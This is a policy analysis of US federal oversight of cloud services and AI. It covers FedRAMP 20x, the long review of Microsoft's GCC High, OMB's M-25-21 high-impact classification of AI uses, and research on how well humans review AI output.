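GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. On the older path, a company mostly describes in writing how it meets each control, and an assessor checks the description. Under 20x, the company must meet Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes that software can test. For example, a company on the older path might explain in writing that employees need a second proof of identity to log in. An automated test can query the login system every day and report any account that lacks one. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that most of an assessment could run continuously in this way for "simple cloud-native services", meaning services built for the cloud from the start.

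In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its authorisations "certifications" and replaced the impact levels with classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to low, moderate and high. FedRAMP's (2026) rules for 20x at Class C, the most common class, differ from the older path as follows.

| | Older path (Rev5) | 20x, Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | A written account of each control | At least two automated methods of checking each indicator |
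| Agency sponsor | Normally needed | Not needed |
| Outside assessor | Hired by the company | Hired by the company |
| Age of the evidence | Often from a yearly assessment | Outside assessment from the past three months, and a package the company has checked within seven days |

So 20x does not remove human assessors, at least at this level. It also makes the company apply in its own name and answer for everything in the package, even if a consultant wrote it. One weakness in the wording is that, although companies must automate checks of the indicators, FedRAMP only recommends that they apply every indicator to every part of the service being assessed. An assessor therefore has to look at what the company chose to test as well as the results.

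Dropping the sponsor requirement removed an obstacle that had little to do with security. A small company with an excellent product might never have found an agency willing to spend months on its paperwork. But the sponsor was also a customer with its own data at stake, and it read the security package before FedRAMP did. Under 20x, the first agency to use a service reads the package after FedRAMP has approved it, when it is more tempting to skim.

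FedRAMP tested the method in two pilots. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 companies submitted complete packages for low-impact services between May and August 2025, and the programme reviewed 13 of them during the pilot. Their quality ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told an audience that "too many of them were not good enough" and that the programme had lacked the staff for so many, MeriTalk reported. FedRAMP nevertheless concluded that the indicators could show a service's security in nearly real time and improve on yearly manual assessments.

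The second pilot, for moderate-impact services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when companies stated clearly what would count as failing a test, and when the assessor had read the code that ran it. But the assessors did not know how deeply or broadly to test. That is a serious gap, since two assessors could do very different amounts of work on the same service and both recommend it. Coalfire, an assessment firm, had worried about ambiguous guidance a year earlier in *FedRAMP 20x Begins to Take Shape*. Assessment firms have a commercial interest in how 20x turns out, but FedRAMP's own pilot confirmed the problem.

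### Chatbots go first

In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the agencies' technology chiefs, urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritise conversational AI. Within days, GSA announced that FedRAMP would, and acknowledged that doing so would delay other FedRAMP projects.

FedRAMP (2025) published the entry criteria. A service had to offer the features large organisations need to manage accounts and control what each employee can do. It had to keep customers' data separate, so that nothing a model learned from an agency's data would leave the agency's environment without permission. At least five of the 24 major agencies had to want it, or the council had to recommend it. It also had to be on GSA's purchasing schedule and able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

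None of these criteria concerns accuracy or bias. That is not a fault in a security programme, and the rule on data separation is useful. But agencies and vendors tend to treat FedRAMP approval as a general mark of quality, and for chatbots that approval also carried the label "priority". An official who saw ChatGPT Enterprise on the priority list could reasonably conclude that it was popular and that its maker expected to meet the security requirements soon, but not that it could summarise a benefits claim correctly.

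OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the interface that lets other software use its models, had obtained a 20x authorisation at the moderate level. It said that use remained subject to each agency's own policies and authorisation decisions. This was a pilot authorisation because FedRAMP did not release its permanent rules until June. The programme began taking Class A applications on 3 August and Class B and C applications on 31 August, and it will stop accepting new applications on the older path on 11 June 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

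In early November the AI search company Perplexity received what headlines called the first full Class C certification. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, explains that Perplexity was the first company to reach Class C through 20x under the permanent rules. OpenAI and about a dozen others already had pilot certifications at the same class, and many more services have Class C certifications from the older path. "Full" therefore refers to the version of the rules, not to a higher grade than OpenAI's. Neither company has shown through this process that its answers are correct.

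### Where the five weeks came from

GSA's best-known figure for the reform predates all of these certifications. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that the time for an authorisation had fallen from over a year on average to about five weeks. It attributed this to its modernisation effort and featured 20x prominently in the announcement.

The figure covers only part of the process. Twelve days earlier, FedRAMP (2025) had reported "under five weeks" as the typical time for its own review of packages that agencies had already authorised. The company's preparation, the outside assessment and the sponsor's review all came before FedRAMP's review. 20x also cannot explain much of the improvement, because only four services had come through it by then, while GSA reported 114 authorisations for the fiscal year.

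FedRAMP gave a more convincing explanation at the end of September, when it said the final review took under 30 days. It had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its board had changed the purpose of the final review. Reviewers would make sure agencies had the information they needed to judge a risk, instead of "trying to eliminate all risk". Moving staff shortened the queue without reducing oversight, but changing the review's purpose probably shortened the examination itself. FedRAMP's figures don't separate the two effects, so the drop to five weeks doesn't measure how much scrutiny was lost, if any.

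The lighter review has a decent defence if the earlier reviews were good. An outside assessor and an agency had both reviewed each package before it reached FedRAMP, so a third full review might find little. But GAO had found around 2020 that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had approved many of the packages anyway. Reviewers then began to examine packages more closely, just as a very large application arrived from Microsoft.

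### Five years with Microsoft

The application was for Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. In March 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published an investigation of the review based on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020 and deployed it, and FedRAMP began its own review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted along the way. Microsoft said that doing this for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Microsoft eventually sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. The two sides met, and months later Microsoft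 sent material that the reviewers considered incomplete, and they met again. According to one reviewer, they never got past email.

FedRAMP's interim director ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft that it would have to start over. Microsoft objected, and at a meeting that December the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with the company. Waterman restarted the review with a new team after he became director in the summer of 2024. The team reviewed only two of the suite's many services, email and Teams, and found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed weaknesses. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions, and warned agencies about unknown risks in a cover report. It did so mainly because several agencies already used the product and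 a refusal would have disrupted them.

Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and had never received the team's harsh assessment. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, conceded that something was always missing from the diagrams but said he had no standard to follow in drawing them. The reviewers said they had sent Microsoft a template, and that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but said that FedRAMP had since gone through significant reforms.

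The case is poor evidence about the current administration's streamlining, because FedRAMP made the decision before President Trump returned to office. It is better evidence about what a long review achieves. When the director ended the first review, he counted 480 hours of staff time and 18 technical sessions over three years. Those hours equal twelve weeks of work for one full-time employee, and most of the five years was spent waiting.

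The delay also weakened the check. Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP reviewed it, and the Justice Department's approval encouraged others to adopt it. A refusal in 2020 would have been awkward for one department, but by 2024 it would have affected agencies across Washington as well as defence contractors. Rejecting any application still incomplete after a short deadline would probably have protected the government better than the long review did.

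Still, because the reviewers persisted, they learned which questions Microsoft couldn't or wouldn't answer, and the cover report included a warning to agencies about this. One reviewer told the Justice Department that every time the team had managed to see inside a "black box", it had found a problem. A faster process with less curious reviewers might have approved GCC High in 2020 without any warning.

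ProPublica did not report that anyone had exploited the gap in the encryption evidence. But in 2023 Chinese hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorised. The Justice Department learned from ProPublica's earlier reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain its systems, including GCC High. Microsoft says it told department officials about foreign engineers before 2020, but concedes that its written security plan did not mention them.

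FedRAMP could face the same pressure again under 20x. It acknowledged in November 2026 that products with pilot certifications were already in wide use across government. If one of these products did not meet the permanent rules, FedRAMP would have to either disrupt its users or find a way to keep it approved.

### Assessors whom the companies pay

Outside assessors are supposed to be independent, but the company under assessment chooses and pays them. In an earlier article, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had enlisted the firm Kratos to guide it through its initial authorisations and then to carry out its annual assessments.

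FedRAMP knew about the conflict of interest and encouraged assessors to tell it privately what they would not put in a report. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos both did so in 2020, saying that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. This suggests that the assessors were competent enough to see the problem but did not want to put it in writing for a client. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says that Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Coalfire did not respond to written questions. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation.

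GSA says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations, and that an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding. Bergin argued, fairly, that FedRAMP approves the assessors and so should take up its doubts with them. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, and few people think those audits are worthless, but that system relies on regulators with the staff to catch auditors who go easy on clients. Under 20x, the company still pays the assessor, and FedRAMP has far fewer people to check the assessor's work.

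According to Waterman, FedRAMP's $22 million budget was cut in half in January 2025, and its headcount fell from 80 to 28 (Federal News Network, *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms*, 2025). ProPublica put the budget at $10 million in 2026, the lowest in a decade, and attributed the cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. Over the same period, FedRAMP approved a record number of services. People who had worked at FedRAMP told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp.

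In September 2025 FedRAMP called its ability to hire and keep qualified people the single biggest risk it faced, and it began recruiting for a new cybersecurity team in 2026. GSA responded to the charge of rubber-stamping by saying that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. That is hard to reconcile with OMB's 2024 memorandum, in which OMB wrote that the programme needed enough expertise to check cloud companies' security claims for itself. FedRAMP still cites that memorandum as its reason for creating 20x.

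The narrower role would be fine if agencies did the analysis themselves. But GAO's findings on eight systems suggest that agencies don't reliably read the reports they already get. Small agencies also joined FedRAMP partly because they lacked the staff to review cloud services on their own.

### Better evidence, fewer readers

FedRAMP makes a good argument for automated evidence. A yearly assessment describes a system as it was on the day the assessor looked, and an engineer can switch off a protection the next morning. A daily test would catch that. Faking test results every day for a year is also harder than faking a demonstration for an afternoon. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment of a former Accenture employee, accusing her among other things of telling colleagues to hide the true state of a cloud platform while assessors watched demonstrations. She has pleaded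 not guilty, and the argument for daily tests does not depend on whether the allegations are true.

In March 2026, FedRAMP sent an emergency message to the security contacts of all 635 cloud services on its Marketplace, most of which had come through the older path. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reported that 80 per cent responded, and took this as a sign that the system worked as intended. But it also means that about one service in five did not respond. A reviewer reading a document would have seen that a service listed a security contact, but not whether that contact would answer in an emergency.

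Automated tests, though, check only what someone thought to test, and under 20x the company usually writes them. Suppose a company tests encryption on the 40 connections between its servers that its engineers know about. All 40 tests pass every day, but a forty-first connection, left over from an old product, is unencrypted. The FedRAMP reviewers asked Microsoft for a map of the whole system to rule out such gaps. Someone with experience has to notice that the list of connections looks too short, and a steady run of passed tests makes it less likely that anyone will look.

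The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Continuous tests are better than yearly documents at showing that known protections are still on, while experienced reviewers are better at finding what a company left out. FedRAMP found in its second pilot that reviews went more smoothly if assessors had read the test code, which suggests the government could have both. Critics worry because the new evidence arrived in the same year that most of the reviewers left. The damage is likely to be greatest for large, old and complicated products such as GCC High, which are very unlike the simple cloud-native services FedRAMP had in mind when it designed the indicators.

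No published audit seems to have tested whether services that came through 20x are more or less secure than other authorised services. GAO described the initiative and its timetable in June 2026 but did not examine its results. FedRAMP bases its view that 20x improves security on its own reading of the pilots. A full audit would have been premature, since the permanent path opened only in August, but some pilot services have had approval since July 2025. An auditor could sample services from each path, have independent testers attack them, and compare how many weaknesses the testers found and how quickly the companies fixed them.

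It would also help to know which agencies use these services. In July 2026 FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse its reviews. Will reports that in November FedRAMP wrote that it lacked the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products. If a tester found a serious flaw in one of them, the public Marketplace would not show how many agencies had authorised the product.

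## How an AI use is classified as high-impact

Nearly every system that handles agency data needs a security authorisation, but the checks OMB designed for AI cover far fewer systems. Under M-25-21, an agency has to test an AI tool, assess its impact, monitor it and offer appeals only if its use is high-impact. This classification therefore determines whether all seven minimum practices apply to the fraud-ranking tool or none do.

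OMB chose this all-or-nothing design in 2024. Some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 wanted several tiers of risk, as in the European Union's AI Act, and others wanted a complete list of covered uses. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) gives three reasons for rejecting both: tiers would have been less streamlined, no list could cover everything the government does, and the risk of a use depends heavily on its context. OMB instead wrote a general definition and a list of uses presumed to meet it, and M-25-21 keeps that structure.

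### Who decides, and what they must write down

An official classifying a tool would normally start with the list of 15 categories that Vought names in M-25-21. Besides fraud detection, they include medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, and risk assessments of people seeking asylum. A tool outside the list can still be high-impact if it meets the general definition.

Under that definition, the tool's output must be a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on something OMB wants to protect, including civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to jobs, housing, credit or critical government services. A decision about someone's benefits easily meets the second condition, so the dispute is usually about whether the output is a principal basis for the decision.

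If the tool is in a listed category, "an appropriate agency official" may still conclude that it does not meet the definition of high-impact. OMB does not specify who is appropriate, so it could be the manager who wants the tool. The official must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer does not have to approve the conclusion but can overrule it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification. If the tool is outside the listed categories, M-25-21 does not require a written reason for treating it as ordinary software.

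An agency can avoid all seven practices by concluding that a tool is not high-impact, which is easier than waiving one of them. A waiver requires the Chief AI Officer's personal decision, a yearly renewal and a report to OMB. A less senior official can conclude that a tool is not high-impact, and that conclusion needs no renewal. The main text of M-25-21 requires agencies to give these conclusions to OMB only on request, although a table at the end lists yearly reporting. The difference makes some sense, because a waiver leaves a risky tool without a safeguard, while the other decision means that the tool was less risky to begin with. But it gives an agency that finds one practice inconvenient a reason to argue that the whole tool falls outside the definition.

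### What counts as a principal basis

The definition uses the phrase "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. For example, an investigator's own judgement could be one principal basis for opening a case and an AI tool's score another. OMB does not explain how much weight an output must have in a decision to count as a principal basis.

OMB says a tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" of the decision. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of the process in a listed category without being high-impact, if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision. The two statements are compatible because the classification depends on how far a person relies on the output, which is much harder to establish than whether someone signed off on the decision.

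OMB also changed the wording of the list. According to the law firm Seyfarth, M-24-10 presumed hiring AI to be rights-impacting if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, had urged OMB not to limit the list to systems that directly control outcomes. The list in M-25-21 covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category. Read literally, this wording makes the presumption almost useless, because an official would have to find that the tool was a principal basis for a decision before presuming it was high-impact. Agencies don't seem to read it that way, since they reported 110 uses in 2025 as presumed high-impact but not actually so. Both memoranda used "principal basis" in the underlying definition, so the change affects an official's initial presumption more than the conclusion a careful official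 should reach.

The classification can also depend on which decision the official considers. Suppose an investigator denies a claim after checking bank records and calling the employer. The ranking tool's score is probably not a principal basis for the denial, because the investigator had much better evidence. But the score is almost the only basis for deciding whom to investigate first, and an honest claimant ranked near the top may wait weeks for rent money. An official can therefore plausibly classify the tool as not high-impact if they describe it as support for denials, but not if they describe it as a way to choose whom to investigate.

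Agencies disagree about whether triage tools are high-impact. Das and colleagues found that agencies classified almost half of the triage tools in the 2025 inventory as high-impact. For the rest, a person still makes each final decision, but the tool influences who gets a quick answer and who gets scrutiny. OMB's definition covers "decisions or actions", not only final ones, so the agencies that classify triage tools as high-impact seem to interpret it better, at least where a delay does real harm.

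Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, makes a similar argument about the Department of Homeland Security's border towers. The towers' software detects people, vehicles and animals, and alerts border agents when it identifies a likely person. The department reasons that the software only signals that something is there. Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. That is a good reason to treat the alert as a principal basis for sending them. It is less clear that sending them has a significant effect, because some alerts will lead to an arrest and others will lead agents to find no one. Froude also makes a broader claim, that people can't review an AI output independently once they have seen it.

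### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has given the most detailed official interpretation of the test. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, sent to all agencies on 27 August 2026, OPM's director advised that most common uses of AI in hiring, including screening résumés and summarising candidates, are generally not high-impact (Kupor, 2026).

Kupor concedes that human oversight does not by itself exempt a tool, but argues that when an official examines the supporting evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, "independent review, evaluation, and adoption supply the decision's own justification". The AI's output is then not a principal basis for the decision. Kupor calls this inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency should look at what justified the decision instead of who signed it. If officials merely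 ratify the AI's answers, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

| What the AI does | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts job descriptions and announcements | An official reviews and revises the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Screens résumés against minimum qualifications | An official decides from the whole application | Officials approve the output without checking the application |
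| Recommends whom to refer or reject | The official records an independent conclusion | The official's reasons only restate the AI's |
| Scores or ranks applicants | An official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can review how the AI reached the score |
| Checks the file before a job offer | Staff verify any flag that could remove a candidate | The output influences the candidate's rating or ranking |

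These conditions are stricter than the headline conclusion suggests. For résumé screening, the official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone. That standard is sensible, but it limits how much time the AI can save. Suppose the AI summarises each of 300 applications in four lines. If the official reads all the applications anyway, the summaries save little time. If the official reads only the summaries, the use is high-impact by Kupor's reasoning. The AI could instead point the official to the relevant page of a long résumé, but the official may then miss a relevant job on another page.

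The standard for scoring is looser because an official may confirm "in summary form" how the AI derived a score. This could mean reading another short document that the same software wrote.

OPM wrote the memo because it thought agencies were being too careful. Its chief information officer, Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" and too often assumed that any AI in hiring had to meet the high-impact standard. Starr argues convincingly that a human resources employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing AI, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Hiring takes 87 days on average, compared with the government's target of 80, and some applicants take other jobs while they wait.

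Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions, but called its treatment of applicant evaluations the "most striking example" of a worrying approach. An AI's summary or recommendation will probably strongly influence who gets a job, yet the agency may not have to apply any of the minimum practices. Anex-Ries also pointed out that a high-impact label doesn't stop an agency from using a tool. Kupor reminds agencies of this too, which somewhat weakens the case for the memo. If agencies were avoiding AI because they thought the label was a ban, OPM could have corrected that mistake without moving so many uses out of the category.

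Agencies must still verify that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly and are accessible to disabled applicants, keep each hiring action auditable, and give applicants a way to have an adverse eligibility decision reconsidered. But OPM (2026) has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its personnel regulations, after the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful. Employers had used the guidelines to check whether a hiring test screened out some groups more often than others. An agency that classifies its résumé screener as not high-impact now has fewer rules prompting it to make that check.

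The memo gives OPM's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Agencies remain responsible for their own decisions. To help them, Kupor attached model wording with a space for the facts of the workflow. Filling in that space carefully would give an agency a useful record, but judging by recent entries in the public inventory, many agencies probably won't take that care.

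### How agencies reclassified their tools

When M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, agencies had to classify their existing tools again. Das and colleagues linked inventory entries for the same tools across years and counted the results.

| Rating in 2024 | Linked uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but not | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
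| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

About five in six of the higher-rated uses became high-impact. Agencies more often exempted uses that they had rated as affecting only people's rights. Of these, 24 out of 102 did not become high-impact, compared with 14 out of 153 that they had rated as affecting both rights and safety.

The bigger problem is that agencies often didn't explain why they reclassified a use. They had to justify the 16 uses they moved to "presumed high-impact, but not", whereas the 28 they moved straight to "not high-impact" needed no justification. They gave no reason for 18 of those 28, including all the ones at Veterans Affairs.

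Agencies could meet a requirement to give a reason while explaining almost nothing. In 2025 the Justice Department listed 32 uses as presumed high-impact but not actually so, counting those without a linked 2024 entry. It justified all 32 with the same sentence, which only denies that the tool meets the definition. One was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product whose outputs the department described identically in both years. In 2024 the department had rated it rights-impacting and left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 the question no longer applied. The sentence may be true of all 32 tools, but a reader can't tell, and someone who had examined 32 workflows would probably have written something specific about at least one of them.

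Some other agencies gave more specific reasons, but these were not always relevant to the classification. Customs and Border Protection wrote that its facial matching for airline check-in was "an option for travelers, not a requirement", which affects how much harm the tool might do but not whether its output is a principal basis for letting someone through. The Department of Energy wrote that several tools were in development and that it had not determined their impact, which is a reason to wait before classifying them. Across all agencies, the 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts.

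Some uses also moved into the high-impact category, though fewer than the table might suggest. Of the 1,045 uses with a lower rating in 2024, 13 became high-impact, 902 became "not high-impact" and 86 have no classification. Agencies acknowledged that the other 44 fell into a category presumed to be high-impact, but then decided that they were not. Including eight high-impact uses whose 2024 rating was missing or unclear, the number of linked uses in the top category fell from 272 to 249, or by about 8 per cent. Some of that decrease may be a correction, since commenters had told OMB in 2023 that its definitions could include innocuous uses.

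The share of AI uses classified as high-impact varies widely between agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services classified two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The share was 23 per cent at Homeland Security, 36 per cent at Justice and 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. The health department listed both of its high-impact uses as not yet deployed, so it did not have to answer the inventory's questions about safeguards for any of its AI. The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

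None of the four health department uses that had needed extra safeguards in 2024 appeared as high-impact in 2025. One of them dealt with reports that a child released from the department's care might be in danger. In 2024 the department wrote that AI would recommend which reports staff should read first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data from the reports and checking that they are complete. The published justification is too short to show whether the department dropped the ranking or just stopped describing it. The lower classification is reasonable if the ranking is gone, because that was the feature most likely to delay staff in reading an urgent report, but if AI still ranks the reports, the children have lost a protection.

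Another of the four, still in development, is meant to "do the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing scholarships. The department didn't even list it as presumed high-impact. Anex-Ries asked whether the department's approach was "a faithful reading of the definition or an opportunistic reading". FedScoop could not establish that any use was misclassified, and a department with many research and office tools would have a low share of high-impact uses anyway. But that alone doesn't easily explain a share as low as two in 450.

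### Two answers for one prison score

The Justice Department reached opposite conclusions about whether PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend, is high-impact. In 2024, the department listed the tool twice and rated it rights-impacting both times. In 2025, according to Das and colleagues, it again had two entries, both of which described the output as a recidivism risk score. The Office of Justice Programs classified the tool as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

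Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners held by the Bureau of Prisons can earn credits towards an earlier move to home confinement or supervised release. Those with a minimum or low risk score can generally use their credits, while those with a higher score may need a warden to approve a petition. The score therefore directly affects when some people leave prison. OMB's list also includes "determinations related to recidivism".

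The Office of Justice Programs includes the research institute that oversees yearly studies of whether PATTERN predicts accurately. Each office may have been classifying its own use of the tool, which M-25-21 allows because it applies to uses of AI rather than to software. But the two classifications would then be reversed, because the Bureau's use of PATTERN can lead to someone being released or held, while a study of its accuracy doesn't. The Bureau could argue that staff review each case and that wardens can grant exceptions, but it would still have to explain why a score that Congress wrote into the conditions for early release is not a principal basis for applying them.

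The different classifications show that the test is loose enough for two offices in one department to disagree about a well-known tool in a listed category, and that nobody reconciled the answers before OMB published them. They don't prove that prisoners lost a safeguard in practice, because the yearly studies continue under the Act whatever the Bureau writes in the inventory.

### How well people review AI output

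Many of these exemptions rest on the assumption that a person who reviews an AI's output will catch its mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people often can't do the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty tool look acceptable. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that a particular form of oversight works before they rely on it. This criticism applies more strongly to the principal-basis exemption than to most of the policies Green studied, because those policies used human review as a safeguard, while an agency that takes a tool out of the high-impact category uses it as a reason to drop the other safeguards.

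An experiment on hiring gives Green some support. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in some conditions up to 90 per cent of the time. They were not federal hiring officials, and the candidates were similarly qualified, so following the AI didn't mean ignoring an obvious error. But officials often have to choose between similar candidates, and rereading the résumés wouldn't have revealed the bias, because each choice looked reasonable on its own. Detecting it would have required comparing results across many applicants, which is closer to what testing and monitoring do.

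Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers in *Just Like I Thought* (2023) and found that, rather than simply obeying the AI, officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers' reliance on their own judgement is reassuring if their first instinct is right, but their review will not catch a mistake they share with the AI.

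In three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one of the experiments, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group. The researchers did not find this among the civil servants in their last experiment, which took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to detect childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert, which would be encouraging for human review.

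The best evidence that review can work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and other records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the family.

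These studies don't support Froude's view that nobody can review an output independently, or the common agency view that a reviewer's presence is enough. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and also found mixed results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI. A reviewer with separate information and good judgement adds something, as in Allegheny County, but one who sees little beyond the AI's own summary probably doesn't.

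Kupor's conditions fit this evidence fairly well, because they require the official to go back to the application. The one-sentence justifications at Justice don't fit it, because they don't indicate what the reviewer sees. Training is also a weak point, since Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established training for operators in only 18.1 per cent of the high-impact uses for which they had to answer the question. The inventory has no training question for uses outside the category.

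Human review is especially weak as a check on triage. Investigators using the fraud-ranking tool might notice that many high-scoring claims from one county turn out to be honest, but they wouldn't notice the fraudulent claims that the tool put at the bottom, because nobody opens those. The agency could mix some randomly chosen claims into the investigators' pile, hide the scores, and compare what they find with what the tool predicted. It could test a résumé screener similarly, by having officials judge a sample of applications without seeing the summaries. Either test would give evidence of whether the reviewers are independent. But M-25-21 requires testing before deployment only for high-impact uses, so an agency that relies on human review to keep a use out of that category doesn't have to test whether the review works.

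## Impact assessment, testing and independent review

If the benefits agency accepts that its fraud-ranking tool is high-impact, it must apply all seven minimum practices, which catch different faults. A test on last year's claims can show how often the tool flags honest people. If the vendor won't reveal how the model works, the agency can run claims through it and examine the results. Monitoring catches problems that start later. For example, if the agency redesigned its claim form and a blank field that used to be a sign of fraud became common among honest claimants, the tool would become less accurate even though nobody had changed it. Training should teach investigators that a score of 90 may not mean a 90 per cent chance of fraud. Human oversight includes a fail-safe where practicable, such as returning to opening claims in order of arrival if the scores stop making sense. Appeals,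 and feedback from staff and the public, can reveal faults that the agency missed.

OMB doesn't set a maximum error rate. The agency has to find out how well the tool works, and one of its own officials then decides whether that is good enough.

### The seven parts of the assessment

The impact assessment is where the agency has to put its reasoning in writing. Vought lists seven things that it must contain.

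An impact assessment starts with the tool's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's current process. For example, if investigators now find fraud in 4 of every 100 claims they open and the tool would raise that to 9, the agency can measure the benefit only because it knows the current rate.

The next part covers the data and what the model can do with them. The ranking tool learned from past investigations. Suppose that for ten years most investigators worked in one county because their office was there. The agency's files would then contain more proven fraud from that county, whether or not its residents cheat more than anyone else, and the model would learn to associate addresses there with fraud. An ordinary accuracy test might well miss this, because the test claims come from the same skewed set of investigations. An attentive reader could spot the problem from a plain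 description of how the agency collected the data.

The agency must then document potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, along with any plans to reduce harm. It must also consider the effects of not using AI, which is fair because honest claimants wait when investigators waste time on poor leads.

This part could also reveal that some claimants have no route of appeal. A benefits agency will already let people appeal a denial, but the ranking tool's most common harm is delay, and a claimant whose file is stuck with an investigator has no denial to appeal. Anyone who lists delay among the tool's likely effects should then ask what the claimant can do about it. M-25-21 lets agencies extend an existing appeals process to cover AI, so the remedy could be as modest as a right to request human review after 30 days.

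Two shorter parts set out when the agency will reassess the tool and what it will cost. The assessment then gives the comments of an independent reviewer, who must look for gaps in it, and ends with the signature of the official who accepts the risk. That official must receive the reviewer's comments when making the decision and can still sign despite a serious objection, though the objection stays in the file.

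### Error rates that an average hides

Uneven errors are harder to catch than a missing appeal, because the agency has to look for them. Suppose it tests the tool on 10,000 claims it knows to be honest, 9,000 from people under 60 and 1,000 from people over 60. The tool wrongly flags 360 of the younger claimants (4 per cent) and 120 of the older ones (12 per cent), perhaps because older people with several small pensions file paperwork that resembles a known kind of fraud. An agency that calculated only the overall rate, 4.8 per cent, might consider it tolerable and miss the difference.

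M-24-10 required agencies to test for such differences between demographic groups and to consider whether other information, such as the number of pensions, could stand in for a protected characteristic like age. Agencies had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the AI for decisions if they couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

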